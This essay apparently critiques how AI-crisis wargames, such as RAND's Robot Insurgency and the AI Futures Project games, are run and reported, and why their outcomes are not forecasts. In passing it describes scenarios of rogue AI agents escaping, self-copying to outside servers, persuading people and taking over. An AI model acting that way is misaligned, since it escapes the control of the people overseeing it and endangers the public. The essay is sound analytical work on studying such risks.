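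The players also proposed steps that would make sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps may be the more practical part of the finding, since they do not depend on tracing attacks, which might never be fast enough.

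It is harder to say how much of the finding came from the players. The organisers had raised the question of blame, but the conflict between the possible responses looks more like the players' own work. However, fictional staff presented the groups with courses of action. The scenario summary for the first turn mentions military options against states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. If the designers had already set these options against each other, the players partly rediscovered a dilemma from their briefing papers. The team revised the courses of action between runs, so an appendix with the different versions would have settled the question.

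Smith and colleagues say in a footnote that they will not judge which policies are best until they have run a single scenario enough times to identify trends. This caveat belongs in the main text, because a reader who misses the footnote could easily mistake the list of capabilities and playbooks for tested recommendations.

The footnote does not specify how many runs would be enough. A more serious problem is that the second turn is scripted, so even a hundred runs would not test any policy, though they would give a much better idea of what players favour. The plans at the end of the report are more promising. Smith and colleagues propose giving future groups the ability to trace the attack quickly, or a version of the scenario in which the country has already protected its infrastructure. Comparing those groups with the first four would at least show whether having what players asked for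 changes their advice.

### What reached the key takeaways

Most readers of a long report stop after the summary, so what goes into it matters a great deal. The Robot Insurgency report has a page of key takeaways, which readers can compare with the findings in the body.

| What players raised | Runs, according to the body | In the key takeaways |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who attacked | 4 | Yes |
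| Shutting down compromised systems | 4 | Yes |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | 4 | Yes |
| International cooperation, including with China | 4 | No |
| AI for cyberdefence | 4 (at least some players in each) | No |
| Plans for informing and guiding the public | 2 | No |
| Secure communications | 1 | Yes |

The last row differs from the others. In the body, participants in one run, which had at most 14 players, pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that the government needed to coordinate its response. In the takeaways, "many participants" indicated that systems could be compromised and that the country would need secure communications and backups. The wording may be technically defensible, because many people did worry about compromised systems, but it combines that widespread concern with a remedy that came up only once.

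All four groups considered cooperation with other countries, including China, vital once they knew that an AI was responsible, but the takeaways omit this, perhaps for good reason. Smith and colleagues call the three capabilities in the summary priorities for participants but do not explain how they were ranked. The report should include the votes if players voted, or name the analysts as the source of the ranking if they chose it.

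### Combining games

Girven announced in October 2025 that RAND would eventually combine results from different scenarios, and several such syntheses followed in 2026. One RAND synthesis, on loss of control, draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Three of its five scenarios are called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. The other two, European Energy and a scenario about the Korean Peninsula, concern energy. Robot Insurgency is not included, although loss of control was its main subject. With about five games per scenario, the synthesis covers a wider range of crises than the Robot Insurgency report but doesn't examine any one of them in much more depth.

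A second RAND synthesis covers 17 games played between October 2025 and February 2026 that took place in Europe or had European scenarios. A report that combines these two groups should count them separately, because they can provide evidence about different people. Europeans responding to an American scenario show how Europeans react, but a game in which Americans play European ministers is mainly evidence about Americans.

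The set of players is clearer in the exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, which took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, for a total of 45 to 60, about three times as many officials as played Robot Insurgency. But each country held only one session, so it's impossible to tell whether a difference in results comes from the country or from the particular people who played. Shamir and colleagues also write in their summary that there are six main issues, but they list seven.

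Adding up the games in these reports would probably count some of them twice. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also draws on 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026. One of its two scenarios, Business and Civil Society, also appears in the loss-of-control synthesis, which covers a shorter period within those dates. European Energy games may likewise appear in both the loss-of-control and the European reports. If each run had a permanent number and each report listed the numbers it used, readers could see how much of the evidence was new.

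Combining games is useful because a need that recurs in different crises is less likely to be a product of one game's script. The need to assess AI systems and companies' claims about them recurs in RAND's reports, and is probably the best-supported message of the whole series. Robot Insurgency players wanted to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players needed to judge whether a company's claim to have reached AGI was true. The European officials wanted independent technical experts to evaluate AI risks, and the economic synthesis recommends that governments stop relying on companies' own reports about their systems.

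Even so, the scenarios contributed a lot to players' requests for better information. Two Moonshots presents players with a company's claim that they cannot easily check, and in the European exercises the government had no trustworthy way to assess the fictional model. Players who lack information in every scenario will keep asking for a way to get it. The notetaking adds to the effect, because a notetaker who has to look for missing capabilities will find some in almost any discussion. Which capability players chose is more informative than the fact that they wanted one, and the choice does vary. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that players facing a pandemic ranked biological surveillance and early warning first.

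For the economic synthesis, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the findings and then had people review them for accuracy and completeness. RAND deserves credit for disclosing this. Because naval analysts had trouble with similar tools, it could also have explained whether the reviewers went back to the original notes or read only the tool's summary. A reviewer who reads only the summary can notice a strange claim but can't tell whether the tool left something out.

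Smaller reports can claim less. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about attacks on a rival's AI industry, and presents the results of early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses". RAND's paper on Tsunami separates lessons about how states might behave from lessons about designing the game. Both choices make readers less likely to mistake a first impression for an established result.

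### How the players disappear

A sentence about a game should make clear whose view it reports. RAND's October 2025 summaries do this almost to excess. All five bullet points in the web summary by Smith and colleagues mention participants, as do all six in the summary by Predd and colleagues. This repetition makes the summaries dull to read, but it also makes them hard to misquote.

Two of the 2026 web summaries instead put their takeaways under headings that are short statements about the world and don't mention players. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Its summary has five key takeaways, and the economic synthesis has four. The text under five of these nine headings does mention players, but people will repeat the headings.

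Societal Warfare gives its first takeaway as "The U.S. response toolkit might be inadequate," then adds that conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses may be insufficient. It doesn't mention who thought so in either sentence. Despite the cautious "might," the takeaway is a bigger claim than "players said the tools were inadequate," because it is a judgement about the real United States with RAND's reputation behind it. The version about players would only report what a few dozen people said in a game, which anyone with the notes could check.

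A correct version would be "Players in the Societal Warfare games doubted that conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough against the fictional Chinese campaign." The writer should use the notes to state how many games included somebody who expressed this doubt. If the doubt was the analysts' own, the sentence should begin with "We infer from the discussions that".

Another takeaway, "Federal-state coordination has critical gaps," has no hedge. According to the same summary's method section, everyone played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a federal body. No one played a governor, mayor or state police chief, so the game could not test how such officials coordinate with Washington. The sentence could read: "Players in federal roles expected state and local officials to face such a campaign first, and worried that those officials would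 lack clear communication with federal agencies. The game included no state or local roles."

Mentioning the players does not always solve the problem. According to a third takeaway, players "found" that hostile stories succeed because their audiences already distrust government and AI firms, but "thought" would be the accurate word. Players in a two-hour discussion could believe this or argue for it, but they couldn't learn whether it is true, because the audiences were fictional and any success the stories had came from the scenario or the facilitator.

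Some claims need evidence from outside the game. One takeaway of the economic synthesis is that the US tax system is not built for an AI economy, because income tax revenue would shrink if growth no longer depended on employment. That may well be true, but the agreement of 10 to 16 people around a table adds very little support. Economists can investigate the claim with tax data and models, and if they have, the report should cite them.

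The attribution of recommendations can shift in the same way. The introduction to the Societal Warfare summary refers to recommendations that players felt would be needed, but further down the page the authors make the recommendations. An official asked to fund one of these measures would want to know whether former officials had called for it during the game or analysts had added it later. Either could be a sound basis for a recommendation, but the official would need to ask different questions about each.

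In the European summary, it is unclear whether one statement describes the fictional scenario or the real world. Shamir and colleagues write that national agencies "lacked a baseline assessment" of how exposed their systems were to AI-enabled attacks. If they mean the fictional agencies in the exercise, the designers may have decided that no assessment existed. If they mean the real agencies of Germany, the Netherlands and France, serving officials had revealed something important about their countries' defences. RAND's one-sentence description of the report shortens this to "identifying governance gaps", so anyone who reads only that description cannot see the ambiguity.

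Writers understandably leave out the players because beginning every sentence with "participants said" is tiresome for readers, but a few well-placed words are often enough to show where a claim came from. In the abstract of their paper on Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) state that they draw on facilitators' experiences, and they limit their conclusions about AI development to "this simulated environment".

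## Why a game's outcome is not a forecast, and what it can still tell

A game's outcome is what some players did under its premises and rules, while a forecast is a claim about how likely something is to happen in the world. It is easy to treat an outcome as a forecast. For example, races between AI companies generally emerge in Intelligence Rising, and Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition.

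A game's outcome is not a forecast, for two reasons. A few runs are a poor guide to what the same game would produce if people played it a hundred times. More runs would help with that problem, but they would not show how likely the game's premises are.

### Four wins in four runs

If a player acting as the AI wins all four runs of a game, and the runs are independent trials of the same game, the exact 95% interval for the AI's win rate in that game is about 40% to 100%. The lower end is the win rate at which four straight wins would happen only one time in forty (0.4 to the fourth power is about 0.026). An AI that wins half the time would still win all four runs once in 16 attempts. Even this interval overstates the precision of the estimate, because the same facilitator often rules on every run, and designers may adjust the scenario along the way.

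The calculation also applies to what players discuss. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups discussed who was behind the attack, and two discussed the public's reaction. If the groups were a random sample of similar groups, between 40% and 100% of such groups would raise the first topic, and between 7% and 93% would raise the second. These ranges overlap too much to show which topic matters more to such groups. The calculation does not apply to the AI's escape, because the designers scripted it.

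More runs narrow the interval. Its lower end rises to 69% after ten straight wins and to 83% after twenty. But a forecast also needs the chance that the premise comes true. The chance of an event happening by the path in the game is the chance of the premise multiplied by the chance that the outcome follows from it. If the premise has a 5% chance and the outcome follows in 75% of such cases, the event has a 3.75% chance of happening this way (0.05 × 0.75). A newspaper that reported this chance as 75% would overstate it by a factor of 20.

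The table below shows how extra runs would affect this estimate. In every row, the AI wins three quarters of the games. For the sake of argument, we assume that the game's win rate is also the real chance that the outcome follows from the premise.

| AI wins | 95% interval for the game's win rate | Contribution if the premise has a 5% chance | Contribution if the premise has a chance between 1% and 20% |
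|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% | 1.0% to 5.0% | 0.2% to 20% |
| 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% | 2.5% to 4.6% | 0.5% to 18% |
| 75 of 100 | 65% to 83% | 3.3% to 4.2% | 0.7% to 17% |

The ranges in the third column narrow a good deal from the first row to the last, but those in the fourth hardly change. Organisers who are unsure whether the premise has a 1% or a 20% chance could run games for years and still not know whether the path contributes less than 1% or more than 15%.

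Military games have the same limit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, played a war over Taiwan 22 times. The RAND researcher Heath (2023) points out in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that the game assumed China had committed itself to invading and the United States had decided to defend the island. Analysts can learn a good deal from the runs about how many ships and aircraft such a war might destroy, but nothing about whether China will invade.

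The 3.75% covers only one path to the event, which might also happen without the premise. If it happened in 2% of the remaining cases, that would add 1.9 percentage points, for a total of 5.65%. The 75% could also be wrong, however many runs produced it. A referee with too much faith in computer security would lower the AI's chance of winning in every run, and one with too little would raise it.

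The estimate of how likely the premise is has to come from outside the game, from sources such as tests of what AI systems can do, records of past incidents and the judgement of people who have studied both. It is often lower than players expect, because a premise usually combines several conditions, and each added detail makes the scenario less likely even as it makes it easier to picture. Robot Insurgency requires four conditions: AI agents can attack vehicles and power systems without human direction, they do so within 12 to 18 months, they spread worldwide before anyone stops them, and they know how to run a factory. If each condition had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

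RAND set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026, and AI agents did not take over the world's factories in that period. This doesn't count against the exercise, because RAND never predicted the attack. For the same reason, the players would have deserved no credit for foresight if something similar had happened.

### Two games with opposite endings

A game's premises can also determine who wins. One player has published an account of two games run by the AI Futures Project. The first resembled a scenario called Plan A, in which the US government is much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player thinks likely. In that game, the US government led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second game, Optimal China, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both the risk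 of extinction and American dominance unacceptable. Most other players acted as they expected the real companies and governments to act, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can return to a race it will probably win, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China has good reason to accept almost any deal Washington offers. In the Plan A game, China could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China asks for a pause, as in Optimal China, it has no comparable leverage over the United States, which has more computing power and more influence abroad.

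This explanation is plausible, but there are others. The second game started only about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which left China little time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively. Chance also sets the AI's goals, so they may have differed between the two games. With one run of each scenario, nobody can separate the effect of national attitudes from those of timing, one person's caution and chance.

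"AIs win half the time" would be a useless summary of these two games. Suppose that the two sets of attitudes were the only possibilities and that each always led to the ending it had here. Someone who gave the American version, in which the AIs lost, a 10% chance should then put the AIs' chance of winning at 90%, while someone who gave it a 60% chance should put it at 40%. These two people disagree about politics in Washington and Beijing, and running more games would not settle their disagreement.

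Other premises are harder to notice than national attitudes. AIs in the second game gained power partly by persuading people, and the player was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. In the later discussion, a reader objected that the game had too few AI factions, since a future world might contain thousands or millions of AIs with different goals. An organiser replied that a handful was a fair approximation because the five largest factions in the game controlled something like 90% of the computing power. That may be right, but it depends on a forecast of who will control computing power in the real world.

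Heath offers a reason why political games are so sensitive to their premises. A game about military questions can rely mostly on data about forces and weapons, and the political background matters little. A political decision, such as whether to escalate or to help an ally, also depends on economic, diplomatic and domestic considerations. In a fictional crisis, the designers have to assume all of these, and any one of them could change the decision. The problem is greater in AI games, because designers often assume even the weapon's abilities.

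Heath also criticises the usual way of making a scenario realistic, which is to add a crisis to today's world. Today's world contains many reasons for peace, so a war that breaks out in it is unconvincing, and players notice. RAND's "Day After" exercises, including Robot Insurgency, use this method. A world in which AI agents could seize factories would probably have been through smaller incidents first, which might have changed its laws and public attitudes. The exercise is therefore better at showing how today's institutions would cope with a surprise than how that world's institutions would respond. That is reasonable to study, as long as the report makes clear which institutions the results apply to.

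Heath's solution is to borrow assumptions from countries that have gone to war, and to play several versions with slightly different assumptions. Designers of AI games have far less history to borrow from, but they can vary the assumptions. Plan A and Optimal China are a start, but a better set would change one assumption at a time and repeat each version, so that designers could trace a difference in endings to its cause.

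### What imagining an event does to judgement

People who understand all of this can still come away from a game overestimating how likely its events are. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic and studied it in experiments with 877 participants. It generally works, because common things tend to be easier to recall, but other influences also affect recall and cause systematic errors. Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, describe one of the experiments, in which people heard a list of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Eighty of 99 participants wrongly thought the list had more people of the sex with the famous names.

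A wargame gives people a detailed example of something that has never happened. The closest experimental evidence on how such an example affects expectations comes from Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but predictions of its win-loss record did not differ reliably between the groups.

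Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event. They gave much the same predictions as those who had only imagined it, so imagining the event was apparently enough to change predictions. Players in AI wargames imagine a disaster and then spend two hours explaining how it might unfold, so an observer might credit the reasoning for a change of mind that imagining the disaster would have caused on its own.

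The effect in the football experiment depended on the question, and imagining a familiar contest, as the students did, is very different from imagining an AI takeover, as officials would. Later experiments suggest that the effect could even go the other way. As Kitzmann and Mistele report, Schwarz and colleagues asked people in 1991 to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve recalled more examples but rated themselves as less assertive, because recalling that many had been hard. A player who struggles to work out how an AI could run a factory might likewise leave the game thinking an AI takeover less likely than before.

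Fiction on a screen can have an effect too. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 2010 experiment in which Karyn Riddle assigned people to watch television programmes that differed in how vivid and how frequent their violence was. Those whose programmes had the most vivid and most frequent violence gave significantly higher estimates of crime. An exercise that opens with 26 deaths in Los Angeles is vivid, though most players see it only once.

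Scenario exercises can mislead experts too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years and described the results in a 2005 book. According to *Expert Political judgment*, an online summary, each expert divided 10 points among three possible outcomes, such as a government strengthening its position at the next election, keeping it or losing it. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of the book, stresses that open-minded and self-critical experts did better than doctrinaire ones, who predicted too much change. But Tetlock also found that scenario exercises could inflate experts' probability estimates. Each future seemed more likely as the experts filled in its details, although the chances of all possible futures together cannot exceed 100%.

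An official who attends several AI exercises could make the same mistake. Suppose she first gives a 10% chance to a major AI-enabled attack by China, 10% to one by terrorists, 5% to one by a rogue AI, and 75% to no such attack. After three exercises she might raise the first three figures to 25%, 25% and 20% but leave the last at 75%, for a total of 145%. Organisers can catch this by asking for the probabilities of all the outcomes at once, including no attack, and requiring them to add up to 100%.

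A game's premise may also affect how much expertise helps. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts on topics such as changes to national borders. The experts' advantage grew in forecasts that assumed Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared in forecasts that assumed a nuclear war before 2022. An AI that seizes the world's factories is arguably more like the nuclear war, because it would upset much of what experts know. If so, players who are former deputy secretaries may be less able to judge what would happen next than their experience suggests.

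None of these studies gave people a wargame report to read, so applying their findings to such reports is an extrapolation. Researchers could test it cheaply by giving some readers a report on an AI escape and others a report on a different crisis, then asking both groups how likely an AI escape is. Organisers could also ask players this question before and after a game. If a player's estimate rose, the organisers would have reason to ask why. The rise would not prove that the player had made an error, because he or she might have learned something true about how an AI could escape.

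### A forecast that used wargames

Some forecasters do learn from wargames. The *AI 2027* website says that about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people informed the scenario. Another *AI 2027* page mentions more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of different people. Both descriptions can be true, but they leave the number of games and players unclear.

Wargames were one of several sources for the scenario. The project's summary, which Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, calls the scenario the authors' "best guess" and lists its other sources as trend extrapolations, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and previous forecasting successes. The authors wrote the story forward until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending, and they later added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

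AI 2027 calls predicting superhuman AI an "impossible task". Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Those trends were less useful from 2027, when it forecast that AI would speed up AI research. Its median guess was that during 2027 AIs would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task, but it described a pace up to about five times faster or slower as plausible.

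Wargames can be useful in such a forecast. A trend line can suggest when an AI might be able to do a researcher's job, but not what a president would do after learning that China had stolen the AI. People who play the president can suggest several responses and expose ones that make no sense. The games therefore help to estimate what would happen if a premise came true, but the likelihood of the premise has to be estimated from other evidence.

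Wargames can also mislead forecasters about what will not happen. When a reader proposed strategies that people in the scenario might have tried, a project member replied that none had come up in the wargames. He agreed that the strategies were plausible and said the players might have lacked imagination. This was the right response, because a few dozen games cannot rule out a move that nobody thought of. But the exchange also shows how naturally a forecaster treats past games as a record of what people would do.

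A game can also lead people to count the same judgement twice. The AI Futures Project's later wargames use the timeline of *AI 2027*, so someone who reads that forecast and then plays the game may feel that the game has confirmed it.

### Whether a game can test a hypothesis

Wargamers disagree about whether games can test ideas or only suggest them. *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (Murphy, 2017) argues that they can do both. Murphy, a US Air Force officer with a doctorate in mathematics, thought the opposing view was more widely accepted. He cites Robert Rubel, formerly of the US Naval War College, who called it "intellectually unsupportable" to treat separate wargames as data points and search them for patterns. Rubel argued that games differ in important ways unless somebody designs them to be repeated, and that players are likely to do things they would not do in a real war.

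Murphy replies that these objections would rule out much of social science. Political scientists learn from case studies that differ in time, place and culture, and psychologists learn from experiments in which people know that little is at stake. Following the statistician Ronald Fisher, he wants researchers to report how strongly a game's result supports a claim and then combine the result with other evidence, and he does not say that a game can prove a theory.

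Murphy is right about hypotheses that concern players. Smith and colleagues have proposed giving future Robot Insurgency groups the ability to trace the attack quickly. Suppose that RAND ran eight groups and gave this ability to four of them, chosen at random. If all four groups without it recommended mobilising against China and none of the four with it did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a split that clean, in either direction, would occur by chance only 2 times in 70, or about 3% of the time. If three groups without it and one group with it recommended mobilising, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 34 times in 70, and RAND would have learned very little.

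RAND could easily run eight two-hour exercises, but keeping them comparable would be harder. The scenario could not change between runs, the groups would need similar members, and the analysts would have to decide in advance what counted as a recommendation to mobilise. Such an experiment would answer Rubel's first objection but not his second, because a real cabinet might still behave differently. The result would therefore need support from other sources, such as historical cases of governments that acted before they knew who had attacked them.

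Replaying a game is a poor way to test hypotheses about the technology. If a facilitator decides whether an AI can copy itself to outside servers, twenty games may produce consistent answers, but they all reflect one person's opinion. Computer scientists can investigate the question directly by testing AI systems in a controlled setting. Murphy draws on the wargaming scholar Peter Perla's idea of a "cycle of research", in which wargames, exercises and mathematical analysis each contribute what they are good at. In an AI version of the cycle, a game might identify when self-copying would matter most, and a laboratory test could then show whether a system can do it.

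### What a single run can establish

Some of the most useful results don't require repeating the game. If a group of experienced officials cannot work out who has the authority to shut down a private data centre, one run is enough to raise the question. It hardly matters how many other groups would have had the same trouble, because a lawyer can answer the question.

Secure communications came up in only one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, which is weak evidence of what officials in general would want. But if a rogue AI could compromise the networks that the government uses to coordinate its response, the danger would be the same however many players had thought of it. An official who reads the report can judge the idea's value by checking which backup networks exist and whether they depend on the same equipment.

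Murphy calls this kind of reasoning abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for choosing the hypothesis that would best explain some puzzling facts. A game supplies the puzzle and perhaps a first guess at the explanation. It can also show that a sequence of decisions is possible, in the limited sense that informed people took each step for reasons that made sense to them. In the invented game described earlier, a company head neglected monitoring because a rival seemed about to launch. That run shows how competition could lead a sensible person to neglect safety, but not how often this would happen.

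Girven writes that the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness", by which he means identifying the decisions, capabilities and playbooks that a crisis might require. He also says that the runs form a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. The two statements are compatible because the second is about the players. More runs can provide better evidence of how people respond to fictional crises, but they are not evidence that those crises will happen.

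Admiral Chester Nimitz famously said, as Murphy recounts, that after the games at the US Naval War College, nothing in the Pacific war surprised him except the kamikaze attacks late in the war. Murphy allows for some exaggeration. Even if the remark were literally true, it would show that the games had covered a wide range of possibilities, which is what a commander needs for preparation. It would not show that they had predicted the war, because Nimitz did not count the events that occurred in the games but never at sea.

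Preparedness does not remove the need for forecasts. A government that cannot afford to prepare for everything has to decide whether to spend more on preparing for a rogue AI or for a pandemic, and that depends partly on how likely each one is. Smith and colleagues justify their choice of scenario by the potential size of the risk, which people often describe as very large. This is reasonable, because a small chance of a great disaster can be worth a lot of effort. A measure that would prevent a loss a hundred times its cost pays for itself on average if the disaster has more than a 1% chance. A path that contributes 3.75% would easily justify the measure, but one that contributes 0.2%, a figure also in the table above, would not. Measures that would help in many different crises, such as backups for the power grid, are easier to justify because they do not depend on one estimate.

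### Wording the uncertainty

Wargamers have long known that their results can be badly wrong. The Strategy Bridge's *Communicating Uncertainty in #Wargaming Outcomes* reports that before the 1991 Gulf War, wargames produced estimates of coalition casualties more than 20 times the actual number, and that the US administration used these estimates in many of its decisions. The author, test pilot Mark Jones Jr., draws on a draft history of wargaming by Matthew Caffrey, who observes that intelligence reports routinely state how confident analysts are in a judgement, while wargame reports rarely do.

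Jones proposes that writers express the outcome in both words and numbers, describe the range of outcomes that could have occurred, and estimate how often each would occur. The first two rules are easy to apply to an AI game. Writers could report that the AI won three of four runs, that its victories took between four and seven rounds, and that the companies agreed to a pause in the remaining run.

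The third rule is useful only if readers understand that the frequency describes the simulations. If the planners had overestimated the Iraqi army, a hundred runs would have produced a hundred inflated casualty figures in close agreement. Such agreement therefore doesn't justify Jones's suggestion that leaders could have relied on the estimate if half the simulations had produced casualties of the predicted size. The much-quoted figure of 95% for nuclear use in one set of language-model wargames is likewise a frequency within those games.

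Writers who want to give a probability for the real world have several ways to express it. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) list four common proposals in foreign policy analysis: estimative verbs, confidence levels, words of probability and numbers. An analyst who thought that AI agents had a 5% chance of carrying out a major attack next year could use any of them:

- **Estimative verb:** "We assess that AI agents could carry out a major attack next year." This is compatible with almost any probability above zero.
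- **Confidence level:** "We judge, with low confidence, that no such attack will happen." This tells readers that the evidence is thin but leaves the probability vague.
- **Word of probability:** "Such an attack is very unlikely." One reader may take this to mean 10% and another 1%.
- **Number:** "We put the chance of such an attack at about 5%." A reader can multiply this, compare it with other risks and eventually check it.

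A single figure without a source can make a subjective judgement look more rigorous than it is, as critics of numerical estimates worry. A range with an explanation largely avoids this problem, as in "Between 1% and 20%, according to twelve specialists whom we asked separately". Confidence levels are still useful next to a number if the writer attaches them to a particular claim. For example, RAND could reasonably have high confidence that all four groups discussed who was behind the attack and very low confidence about whether such an attack will ever happen.

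For the invented game in which the AI won three of four runs, an honest summary might read:

> The AI won three of four runs. Every run began from the premise that AI agents could already operate for weeks without supervision, and a facilitator decided whether their attempts to copy themselves succeeded. The game gives no evidence of how likely that premise is. Before play, we asked the players how likely they thought it was, and their estimates ranged from under 1% to 30%, with a median of 5%.

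If the organisers did not ask for estimates, the last sentence should be that nobody has estimated how likely the premise is. That is less satisfying to read, but it stops readers from mistaking the win rate, the only percentage they can find, for the probability of the premise.

Small phrases matter as much as numbers. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible "because of the extent of the proliferation" that the scenario presented. Without the reference to the scenario, the sentence would become a general claim that nobody can stop a rogue AI. Shamir and colleagues are less careful in their web summary, which says that international negotiations "were too slow during the crisis". Someone who read that sentence on its own might not know which crisis it meant. Adding "in the scenario" would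 make that clear, and "in all three exercises, players found" would be better still if that is what happened.

A bare disclaimer such as "this exercise is not a prediction" is worth printing but probably not enough. According to Kitzmann and Mistele, Carroll's students knew that the events they imagined were hypothetical, but imagining them still changed their expectations. Readers learn from a disclaimer what to disregard but not what to use instead, and people who retell the story tend to leave the disclaimer out. A disclaimer did not stop people from taking Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in October 2019, for a prediction.

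Describing other ways the game could have ended should help more, but a long list may backfire. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports two studies in which people listed either 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Those who listed 12 found it hard, took this as a sign that there were few alternatives, and became more convinced that the real result had been foreseeable. The effect disappeared when they attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. These studies concerned events that had already happened, so they are only a rough guide to forecasts. They suggest that a report should describe two or three alternative endings itself, in as much detail as the dramatic one, instead of asking readers to imagine them. The AI Futures Project could do this by publishing accounts of Plan A and Optimal China side by side.

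## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Outsiders can't use a report that the sponsor withholds, however well it separates premise from outcome and words its uncertainty. Most organisers of closed exercises release only some of their material, and their choice determines which mistakes outsiders can catch. Readers need the scenario to tell whether the designers scripted the AI's escape, and a table of participants to tell whether "officials" means three former deputy secretaries or nine junior analysts.

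### Six options

| Option | What outsiders can check | Main reason for it | Main reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report with names | Premise, rules, players and reasoning | Public accountability, and other researchers can find errors | Serving officials may speak less freely |
| Report without names | The same, except who held which view | Players can admit ignorance or disagree with policy | In a small group, readers may guess who spoke |
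| Readout only | Usually the premise in outline | Quick, with little risk of a leak | The organisers choose every sentence |
| Scenario without results | The premise | Other groups can play it | Nobody learns what the players did |
| Results to participants only | Nothing | The people who must fix the problems hear about them | Nobody outside can press for the repairs |
| Classified or unpublished | Nothing, sometimes not even that the game took place | Protects real weaknesses | Errors survive, and others repeat the work |

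RAND's reports on its "Day After" exercises leave out names. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) is closer to a readout. It outlines a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy uses AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders can respond. The Army asked people from industry which existing AI tools would help. Companies that sell such tools have an interest in the answer, so a reader would want to know who proposed what.

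Organisers often close a game to outsiders so that players will speak candidly. A serving official who doesn't know whether the government can legally shut down a private data centre may admit it among colleagues, but probably not in front of a reporter. That admission could be the most useful thing said in the game, so the argument is a good one, although it rests more on common sense than on evidence. Some politicians will play in front of the press. In April 2023, the Associated Press watched members of the House select committee on China simulate a war over Taiwan, but nobody knows what they would have said in private. Organisers could investigate by giving similar groups the same scenario, telling half of the groups that a report will name the players, and counting how often players in each half admit that they don't know something.

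Security matters more when the players know secrets. Officials who know the state of the government's backup networks may reveal a real weakness by the way they plan around it, while analysts who are only guessing give nothing away. Hazardous technical detail is easier to deal with, because it usually fills only a small part of a report and an organiser can remove it and still publish the players' decisions. Readers of RAND's pandemic scenario, for example, need to know that an AI-generated virus got out, but not how to make it.

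Sponsors rarely give embarrassment as a reason for withholding results. It is hard to detect because a sponsor who fears ridicule can usually find something in a report that seems to justify withholding it on grounds of security or candour. The amount withheld can be a clue. If the stated worry is a list of vulnerable ports, removing the list should be enough, and a sponsor who withholds the whole report may have another motive.

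### The working rules

The best-known non-attribution rule is the Chatham House Rule, which a London institute of that name drew up in 1927. People at a meeting may use what they hear there, but they may not reveal who said it, where the speaker works or who else attended. The rule gives less protection in a small game. RAND's first Robot Insurgency run had only one current or former principal among its 14 players, so anyone who knew the guest list could identify the source of a remark attributed to "a principal in the first run". A writer can give run numbers for what a group discussed and omit them from remarks that only one person could have made.

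Organisers should agree with players before the game on what may be published. If they ask for consent afterwards, the players who did badly have the most reason to refuse, and if they do, the published record will make the group look more competent than it was. Players need to know who will read the notes, whether they may be quoted anonymously, and whether a freedom-of-information law could force the organiser to release the record. Where such a law could apply, a government department can't promise to keep the record secret.

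Classification legally restricts access to government information. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage disclosure could do to national security. President Obama's 2009 order forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't read a classified report to check whether they obeyed.

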